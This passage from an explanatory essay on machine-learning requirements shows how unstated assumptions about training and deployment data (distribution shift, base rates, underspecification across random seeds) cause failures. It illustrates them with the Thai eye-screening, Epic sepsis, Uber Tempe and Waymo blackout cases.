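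This seems the best way to keep S and D apart, because it gives the developer a demand that the model can clearly fail and puts the claims about the world where domain experts can examine them. However, R no longer follows strictly from D and S. Even if every statement in D is true, a good result on the list only makes a good result in use likely. Kästner describes this as a change from deductive reasoning, which derives conclusions from rules, to inductive reasoning, which generalizes from observations. The claims in D are also harder to check. The owner of the lift could measure the stopping distance of one brake, but the makers of the watch have to know how thousands of people they have never met will fall.

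## How does training data come to stand for assumptions nobody wrote down?

The watch's makers usually treat a good score on recordings they held back from training as evidence that the watch will work. Whether the score is good evidence depends on a claim about the world that developers rarely write down, because they take it for granted when they test a model in the standard way.

### What a test score measures

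Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, makes this claim explicit. Let x be an input, such as ten seconds of sensor readings, and y the correct label, "fall" or "no fall". A model h turns x into a predicted label. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. The true risk of the model is its average loss over all the cases that a probability distribution p produces:

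L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from p

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows p. Developers calculate the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over the n examples they have:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

On the training examples, the empirical risk is usually too low, because the training procedure picked h for fitting them. Seldin's extreme case is a model that copies the label of the nearest training example. It makes no errors on the training set, however badly it does elsewhere. On examples that played no part in choosing h, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of L(h), and a standard inequality limits how far it is likely to be too low:

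P(L(h) ≥ L̂(h) + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 held-out recordings and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. If the watch gets 3% of those recordings wrong, its makers can be confident that L(h) is below 5%.

The developers must make sure that the recordings are independent of each other, which 10,000 recordings of the same ten people are not. They must also not use the test set to choose between models. If they test 1,000 models and keep the best, the bound becomes 1,000 times as large, or about one in three. Seldin thinks that researchers have overfitted many popular public datasets in this way, because successive groups try new methods on the same data and publish the ones that perform best.

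Careful developers can deal with both problems. But L(h) is an average over p, the distribution that the recordings came from, and R is about the people who wear the watch. If the events in their lives follow a different distribution q, the inequality gives no information about the average loss under q. To get from the test score to a claim about the watch in use, the developers must also assume that the training and deployment distributions match (p = q). In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes classical learning theory as concerned with how large a sample must be for training to find nearly the best model available. A larger sample makes ε smaller, but it doesn't bring p closer to q.

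In Jackson's terms, this premise belongs in D. It is an indicative statement about the wearers, their watches and the people who made the recordings, and the developers can't make it true by training the model better.

### Six claims in one premise

Nobody could check p = q as it stands. For the watch, it includes at least these claims:

- **Which cases occur.** Wearers move and fall in the ways that the people in the recordings did. This is false if wearers slide out of armchairs and the volunteers only fell from standing.
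- **How often they occur.** Falls make up the same share of events in use as in the recordings.
- **How the watch measures them.** The same movement produces the same readings. A new accelerometer, or a looser strap, could make this false.
- **What the labels mean.** The people who labelled the recordings counted the same things as falls as the emergency services do.
- **Which features go together.** If falls in the recordings always came with a hard jolt, they always do in use.
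- **The outputs change none of this.** Wearers don't start to move differently because of what the watch does. Seldin's example is a program that predicts congestion on a network link, whose predictions become wrong once engineers use them to reroute the traffic.

These claims overlap mathematically, since they are all about one joint distribution, but separating them is still useful because different people can check them. A nurse in a care home knows how residents fall, and an electronics engineer knows whether the new accelerometer reads higher than the old one, though neither could say anything useful about whether p = q.

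The premise is also stronger than it has to be for the watch to work. Walking might make up far less of the recordings than of the wearers' activity, so that p and q differ, but a model that never mistakes walking for a fall will work just as well. D only has to contain the weaker claim that p and q don't differ in any way that affects how well this model works. That claim is much harder to write out, because the developers first have to know which differences would affect the model.

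Researchers usually classify differences between p and q by which part of the distribution changes. One can write the joint distribution as p(x)p(y|x), the inputs and then the label for each input, or as p(y)p(x|y), the labels and then the inputs that go with each. This gives three standard types of distribution shift:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not: q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y|x) = p(y|x).
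- In label shift, the share of each label changes but the inputs that go with it do not: q(y) ≠ p(y) and q(x|y) = p(x|y).
- In concept shift, the same input calls for a different label, or for the same label with a different probability: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x).

New kinds of movement cause covariate shift if the readings still show whether somebody fell. A change in the number of falls is label shift if falls and other movements each look the same as before. Concept shift occurs if the emergency services decide to count a slide from a chair as a fall. A new sensor can cause covariate shift, or concept shift if a reading that used to mean a fall now means that somebody sat down. Features that stop being correlated can also cause either, and outputs that change the wearers' behaviour can cause any of the three.

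The types can overlap. When falls become rarer, an ambiguous reading is less likely to come from a fall, so p(y|x) also changes, even though the definition of a fall stays the same.

A developer who has shown that a model copes with one kind of change cannot assume that it copes with others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examines this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. It divides each step into five parts that can change: the starting situation, what the program observes, how the system carries out the actions it selects, how the world responds, and how the reward depends on the result. In published benchmarks and the paper's own experiments with small grid worlds, the ranking of the methods depended on which part had changed, and no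 method was best throughout. The paper also reviews a selection of studies, none of which had tested a change in what the program observes, such as a new sensor would cause.

### The same watch with fewer falls

The claim about how often cases occur is easy to overlook, because it can fail without any change in the individual falls. Suppose the watch examines every sudden movement. On the developers' test recordings, its sensitivity, or recall, is 95%, and its specificity, the share of other movements it correctly ignores, is 99%. R includes the condition that most alarms are real, because responders who keep arriving to find nobody hurt will stop hurrying.

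Among the test recordings, 10% are falls, because the developers asked volunteers to fall many times. In use, only 1% of sudden movements are falls. For 10,000 events, the numbers are:

| | 10% of events are falls | 1% of events are falls |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 1,000 | 100 |
| Falls reported | 950 | 95 |
| Other events | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 950/1,040 = 91% | 95/194 = 49% |
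| Errors of both kinds | 140 (1.4%) | 104 (1.04%) |

The model is identical in both columns, and so are its sensitivity and specificity. R holds in the test and fails in use because one number in D was wrong. In general, if a share b of events are falls, the share of alarms that are real is

0.95b / (0.95b + 0.01(1 − b))

This is above one half only if b is greater than 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%. The developers could therefore have written the assumption down as "at least 1.04% of the sudden movements that the watch examines are falls". A care home could check that with a month of records.

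The last row of the table shows why an error rate is a poor substitute for R. Half of the watch's alarms are false in use, yet it makes fewer errors than in the test. This is because it is wrong about 5% of falls but only 1% of other events, and other events now make up a larger share. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives the general rule that, with two kinds of case, the change in risk equals the change in one kind's share times that kind's risk minus the other's. Here that is (0.01 − 0.10) × (0.05 − 0.01) = −0.0036, which is the drop in the error rate from 1.4% to 1.04%.

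The usual loss function weights a missed fall and a false alarm equally, but the people who depend on the watch would not. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner (the house) and a false alarm costs 2,000 (the call-out). The owner of a more expensive house would want a different trade-off between the two errors.

Poudel studies stock markets, which switch between calm periods and crises. In 25 years of data on stock indices, his rule's main ingredients correlated fairly well with how much worse models did after training (a rank correlation of 0.73) when he used the proportion of crisis days that actually followed. When he estimated the penalty from the training period alone, he found no significant correlation. This is a preprint by an independent researcher and covers one domain, but the difficulty is general, because a developer can know exactly which frequency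 a model depends on and still be unable to predict it.

### Covid-19 scans and the age of the patient

A developer might think to ask how often falls happen, but assumptions about which features occur together are harder to notice, because they can enter the data without anyone having believed them.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers building models to detect the disease in chest scans needed scans of people without it for comparison. One widely used collection consisted of scans of children. Giunchiglia and colleagues, citing an earlier report, write that the resulting models told adults from children instead of detecting Covid-19.

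Suppose that all the Covid-19 scans in a training set come from adults and all the others from children. Training favours any pattern in the scans that predicts the label, and the size of the rib cage predicts it perfectly. The developers then test the model on held-out scans from the same two sources, where a model that only estimates age gets every scan right. In an adult ward where one patient in ten has Covid-19, the same model labels every patient as having the disease, and nine out of ten of its alarms are false.

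Somebody chose a convenient collection of scans, and somebody else combined it with another. The combined data affected training as if the developers had believed that a patient has Covid-19 if and only if the patient is an adult. Nobody wrote down this domain assumption, and no doctor would have accepted it. A feature like age, which predicts the label in the data for reasons that don't hold when the model is used, is called a spurious feature, and a model that depends on one has learned a shortcut.

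Whether the data forced the models to take this shortcut depends on how clearly the disease shows up in a scan. If some infected patients have lungs that look normal, no model that examines only the lungs can identify them, while a model that estimates age still gets them right. The shortcut then gives the best possible test score, and better training makes the problem worse. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeons' judgement may have used information that isn't in the image, in which case a model would have to use the marks to get the best score.

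If the disease always shows, however, a model that examines the lungs and a model that estimates age can both score 100%. Since the data don't distinguish between them, which one the developers get depends on details of training that they didn't choose for that purpose. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and argue that it is common even where nothing is obviously wrong with the data.

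### Fifty models with the same score

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes on the disease at rate β and stays infectious for T days. At the start, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/T. Early data can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and T separately.

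The pairs β = 0.3, T = 10 and β = 0.7, T = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks of data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of T. Epidemiologists address this with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious. This adds to D a written assumption that the data couldn't supply.

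Nobody can list the equally good solutions for a neural network like this, so D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like the network's starting weights. They checked that the resulting models scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. If all failures were structural, models that differ only in their seed should fail in the same way.

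Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, from scratch. They also adapted a bigger network, BiT, already trained on a much larger collection of images, to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial distortion, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

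| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores vary about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The two sets of scores are barely correlated, so a developer couldn't use the ordinary scores to pick the best model for pixelated photographs. Doing well on one distortion also hardly predicts doing well on another, and no single model is good at everything.

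In the same table, pixelation lowers the accuracy of all 50 ResNet-50 models, by 56 percentage points on average, and the models differ from one another by a few points. Most of the accuracy lost on distorted photographs therefore comes from a weakness the models share, and underspecification makes the size of the loss somewhat unpredictable.

Models can also disagree more than their average accuracy suggests. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, although their accuracy on ObjectNet was almost the same.

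An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to the claim about measurement in the list above. They trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The models' scores varied more on the new camera than on the familiar ones, and the smaller number of test images from the new camera did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A hospital that tested both only on the familiar cameras would not have seen this difference.

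A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker results. Ten models appeared to differ in how well they did on different skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The fourth gave p = 0.03, which is weak evidence when four types were tested, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

The clearest evidence on which features go together comes from language. The team trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". They measured how much closer each model placed an occupation to one sex than to the other, and compared this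 with the share of women in that occupation in American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. A model could therefore do the task well without relying much on gender, but the training procedure did not reliably produce such a model.

The same thing happens in genetics with much simpler models. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a formula that predicts a trait can use any variant in such a group to stand for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from these groups. All did about equally well on British people, but a formula's performance on them only weakly predicted its performance on people from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

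### Choosing an assumption at random

These experiments show why developers can't tell from the data or the test score which parts of p = q a model needs. Suppose they train the fall detector twice with different seeds, and both versions detect 95% of the falls in the test. One responds mainly to the jolt of the impact, and the other to the stillness afterwards. The volunteers in the recordings fell hard and then lay still, so the test can't distinguish the two versions. Only the stillness version calls for help when a wearer slides out of an armchair without a jolt and lies still, unable to get up, and only the jolt version does when a wearer falls hard and spends the next minute struggling to stand.

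The satisfaction argument for one watch depends on the assumption that falls come with a jolt, and the argument for the other on the assumption that people who have fallen lie still. When the developers ship one of the watches, they adopt its assumption, which they have in effect chosen by choosing a random number. Retraining with new data may replace that assumption with another, even if the test score stays the same.

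A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that this is not limited to a few datasets. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simple network whose first layer is random. For any such network, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but hardly affects another network with the same test score and different random weights. The shift has to be chosen for that particular network, and ordinary changes in the world may never produce it. But the result does mean that no single list of harmful shifts applies to every model that passes the test.

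Later papers have mostly built on these findings instead of testing them again. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging research. Christodoulou and colleagues had estimated that 86% of image classification papers carried a more than 5% risk that their claim to beat a rival method was false. The 2025 paper adds variation between random seeds to the calculation and shows by simulation that researchers then need even stronger evidence for such a claim. This is a narrower use of "underspecification", because variation between seeds also affects ordinary test scores and need not involve any change in the world. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) restates the finding that models with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently under shift. It also notes that researchers still commonly report results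 from a single seed, despite evidence that a different seed can reverse a conclusion. A single-seed result doesn't show whether another model trained by the same procedure would behave the same way.

### Unstated assumptions in ordinary software

Ordinary programs also rest on assumptions that nobody wrote down. The A320's thrust-reverser logic, designed without machine learning, relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the ground has both landing-gear struts compressed. Similarly, a program that stores surnames in 20 characters depends on no surname being longer than that.

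Handwritten and learned components both depend on unstated assumptions, but they differ in how people can look for them. An engineer who reads the rule "open the reversers if both struts are compressed" can ask when an aircraft might be on the ground with a strut extended, because the struts appear in the rule. The weights of a fall detector aren't labelled "jolt" or "stillness", and the training data contain both without showing which one the model uses. Two programs that implement the same written specification S also depend on the same facts about the world, at least for the requirement that S is meant to fulfil, whereas two models that learn from the same data may depend on different facts.

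In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction using the same formula, D, S ⊢ R. They argue that writing down D matters more for learned systems, because their behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about the training distribution, the conditions of use and how the data represent the world. Their example is an automatic braking system with a learned pedestrian detector and hand-written braking rules. In a driving simulator, they found failures involving, among other things, children, bad weather and pedestrians crossing from left to right.

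An engineer reviewing the design might well have thought of children and bad weather, but would be very unlikely to list "pedestrians cross from right to left" among a braking system's assumptions, because no engineer would write a rule that depended on it. This is one example from a simulator, and it doesn't show how often learned components fail this way compared with hand-written ones. Large programs also contain dependencies their programmers don't know about. But an engineer who finds one can usually trace it to a line of code and correct it, whereas the detector's developers have to collect more data, retrain, and check what else has changed.

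### Does broad pretraining make the premise safe to ignore?

Another objection is that the argument applies only to models trained on small, narrow datasets. Developers now often adapt a model pretrained on an enormous, varied collection of data. If that collection contains nearly everything, few cases in use will fall outside it, and whether p = q hardly matters.

The ImageNet results partly support this. BiT had learned from far more images than ResNet-50, but it was also a larger network, so its better results can't be attributed to the data alone. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and got twice as many of the ObjectNet photographs right. Two BiT models disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs, half as many as two ResNet-50 models did. Pretraining clearly makes the assumption about which cases occur weaker and more likely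 to be true.

Pretraining did not make identically trained models equivalent. On images with altered contrast, the BiT models varied about twice as much as the ResNet-50 models, even though the BiT models all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in how the researchers adapted it. Pretraining can also introduce differences. In a second BERT task, which involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other in how much they relied on gender. Somebody who downloads a pretrained model therefore takes on assumptions that depend on the random seed another team used.

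BERT is old, and there is little evidence on more recent models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine versions of Pythia, a family of language models released for research, which van der Wal and colleagues had trained with different seeds. It uses KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to text. Two of the nine versions differed greatly from all the others. Those two are poor examples of underspecification, because they had also gone through sudden jumps in training loss and were outliers in performance, so an ordinary test would have exposed them. The other seven were closer together. That is mildly reassuring, but these are small models with 410 million parameters, and two models that give similar probabilities to general text could still behave differently on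 a particular unusual input.

The objection also covers only some of the six claims. Pretraining data may include every way of falling, but that doesn't establish how often residents of a particular care home fall, what the local emergency services count as a fall, or whether next year's watch will have a different accelerometer. Those are facts about the place where people use the model, and some don't exist yet during pretraining.

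A better model can leave more room for error. Suppose pretraining raises the fall detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% and leaves its sensitivity at 95%. If 1% of sudden movements are falls, the watch now produces about 10 false alarms for every 95 real ones, so 91% of alarms are real and R holds again. R still depends on an assumption about how often falls occur, but the minimum frequency is lower. If fewer than about one sudden movement in 950 is a fall, most alarms are false again.

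## What breaks after deployment when the assumptions are false?

The fall detector is a textbook example, and its failures are hypothetical. Four systems that people used, two in medicine and two on the road, show how domain assumptions fail in practice. Three of the cases date from 2018 to 2021. Their accuracy figures don't show how well current models perform, but researchers and investigators documented these cases unusually well.

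### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients may notice nothing until their sight is failing. Thailand therefore screens people with diabetes by photographing the backs of their eyes. Before Google supplied a model that grades the photographs on the spot, nurses in the clinics it worked with assessed them, some much better than others, and then sent them to an eye specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when eleven clinics used the model.

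The requirement R is that patients who need a specialist see one quickly and that other patients don't make an unnecessary trip. The learned component either grades a photograph or rejects it because the quality is too poor to grade. When it rejects a photograph, the clinic still has to refer the patient, because nobody has ruled out the disease.

Google had good evidence that the grades were accurate. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a model with human graders on 25,326 images from the right population, patients in Thailand's screening programme. But all the images were "gradable", so the comparison measured only how well the model grades clear photographs. R also depends on how often nurses can take clear photographs, so D had to include the assumption that they nearly always can.

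Of the 1,838 photographs that nurses submitted in the first six months, the system rejected 393, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken, and in bright light a patient's pupils stay small, which makes the photograph darker. Nurses were annoyed when the system rejected images that they could read themselves. Slow uploads over the clinic's internet connection also held up the queue.

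A 21% rejection rate can undermine R more than the model's mistakes do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need a specialist, and that the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% on clear photographs (round numbers, not Google's). If every photograph is clear, the clinic refers 95 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, so 68% of its referrals are necessary. If the system rejects 21% of the photographs at random, the clinic refers those 210 patients and about 111 of the rest. Only 96 of these 321 patients (30%) need a specialist. The model is as accurate as before and the clinic misses no more patients, but the specialists have more than twice as many people to see.

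The simplest repair is to make D true by darkening a room. Changing S so that the model grades murkier photographs would reduce rejections, but its accuracy on them would need separate testing. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, planned for rejections by counting ungradable images among the reasons for referral, and regional specialists checked every image. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Across all reasons for referral, 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred, a figure that a health ministry needs when deciding how many specialists to train.

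### Epic's sepsis alarm

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) gives an in-hospital death rate of 12.5% to 15%. Prompt treatment improves the odds of survival. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

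The requirement, R, is that clinicians learn of a developing sepsis case early enough to do something they weren't already doing. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the counts were:

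- 2,552 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 843 of them (33%) and missed 1,709.
- It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, or 18%, so about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.
- Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. The other 660 had.

By that count, one alert in 38 (6,971/183) concerned a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late. This is much closer to a measure of R than the AUC is, because the AUC gives full credit for a high score even when doctors are already treating the patient.

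At least three assumptions lie behind these figures. One is that patients at a hospital installing the model are similar enough to those in Epic's data. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later comparison of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

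Another assumption concerns the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The researchers and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients or hospitals. A billing code records what a hospital charged for and doesn't show when the patient became ill.

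Epic gave an AUC of 0.76–0.83 for its sepsis model, and Michigan found 0.63. They used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so the two figures don't show how much of the drop came from each difference. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study.

The remaining assumption is that the model's alert will come before the doctor suspects sepsis. The model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are excellent predictors of sepsis in old records because doctors write them when they suspect it. A model that relies on these orders scores well on those records, but its alert arrives after the doctor already suspects sepsis.

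In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before using it. These changes address the label, the timing and the population, respectively. Each hospital has to judge whether they are enough, because the model's accuracy varies so much with the mix of patients. Even a hospital that retrains the model on its own records still has to count how many alerts reach a clinician before treatment starts.

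### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go:

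| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
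| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected her in time to stop. It was travelling at 44 mph and she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² of deceleration, building up at no more than 5 m/s³, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 41 metres.

The system failed to brake because of how it predicted her path. It assigned each object a goal based on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It combined the goal with the object's previous positions, but whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

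When the system finally detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, another rule made it delay braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and the human operator had a chance to take over. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up anyway. If braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Developers normally use learned components to label objects from sensor data, and the changing labels look like errors from such a component. The lane-following goals, the discarded history, the one-second pause and the braking limits look like engineers' decisions. If so, the learned component produced an unreliable label, and hand-written rules turned it into a false prediction.

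The system predicted this woman's path by assuming that bicycles follow their lane and that an object with a new label can be treated as a new object. Both assumptions are wrong about someone walking a bicycle across a road. People often describe the false assumption as "pedestrians cross only at crossings", and the NTSB partly supports them, since it found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could still predict their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. But it never labelled this woman a pedestrian, so a rule about where pedestrians cross did not apply to her.

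Uber's staff knew that people crossed the road outside pedestrian crossings. Test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's written conditions for testing in Tempe covered speed, road type, weather, road surface and light, but not where people walk.

As a fallback, the company's satisfaction argument assumed that an attentive operator would take over in an emergency. This assumption, which van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, was also false. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the time looking down. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, much as the Warsaw investigators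 put the crew's actions ahead of the braking logic. The NTSB also cited research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the less well people monitor it. Improving the driving system could therefore make Uber's fallback assumption less likely to hold.

Uber changed S. The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, kept an object's history when its label changed, and braked without the pause. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It had disabled that system during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Uber went back to two people per car and made the task easier by restricting testing to a one-mile loop at 25 mph.

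Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the impact. Neither company was neutral, but tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, are consistent with Volvo's results.

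### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in that area went out. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

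R includes getting passengers through the city safely and keeping out of the way of ambulances and fire engines. Asking for confirmation helps keep passengers safe, but it helps the cars keep out of the way only if the answer comes quickly. That depends on the assumption in D that the cars will not all request help at once.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each asks for help once every 200 minutes on average, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. Requests then average four a minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than ten requests arrive in only about one minute in 350, so hardly any car waits.

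In the earlier, quiet conditions, the staff had two and a half times the capacity they needed. Now suppose that a blackout makes each moving car send a request once every 40 minutes. Twenty requests arrive in the first minute and the staff answer ten. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped in the street and the 400 still moving send only ten requests a minute (400/40 = 10). Each stopped car then waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

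Waymo (2026) gave the real figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not continue without outside help. The car later drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, and someone had to collect it in the others.

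Waymo points out that not all these stops happened at dark traffic lights. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so even if every long stop had been at one, over three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Dark lights alone therefore can't explain the failure, which set in once requests came in faster than people could answer them.

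The city's figures show the effect on R. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

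The hotline was the backup for when a car got in the way of an emergency crew, but the blackout overloaded both the hotline and the remote staff. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* records that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and blamed the surge in requests for the slow answers from both. Similarly, the A320's two landing measurements failed together on a wet runway.

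Both filings come from interested parties. Waymo was aware of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four such incidents and thought the true number was higher. The city also admits that it can't cleanly separate the problems the cars caused from those the blackout caused. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both said they were looking into the incident.

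The assumption seems to have been true once. Waymo adopted the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and writes that they worked during smaller outages. When few cars are on the road, a small team can clear the queue of requests even if a single cause triggers them all. As the fleet grew, the assumption became false, although the cars still behaved the same way at a dark light. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without an effective response.

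Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to request help less often, and it has an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. In the invented example, halving the requests would reduce the queue from 400 cars to a few dozen. This fix works for power cuts that somebody marks promptly. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, raises the more general problem that some stalled cars were blocking others. Staff may therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. An earthquake could also make many cars request help at once, for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless car safety, wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

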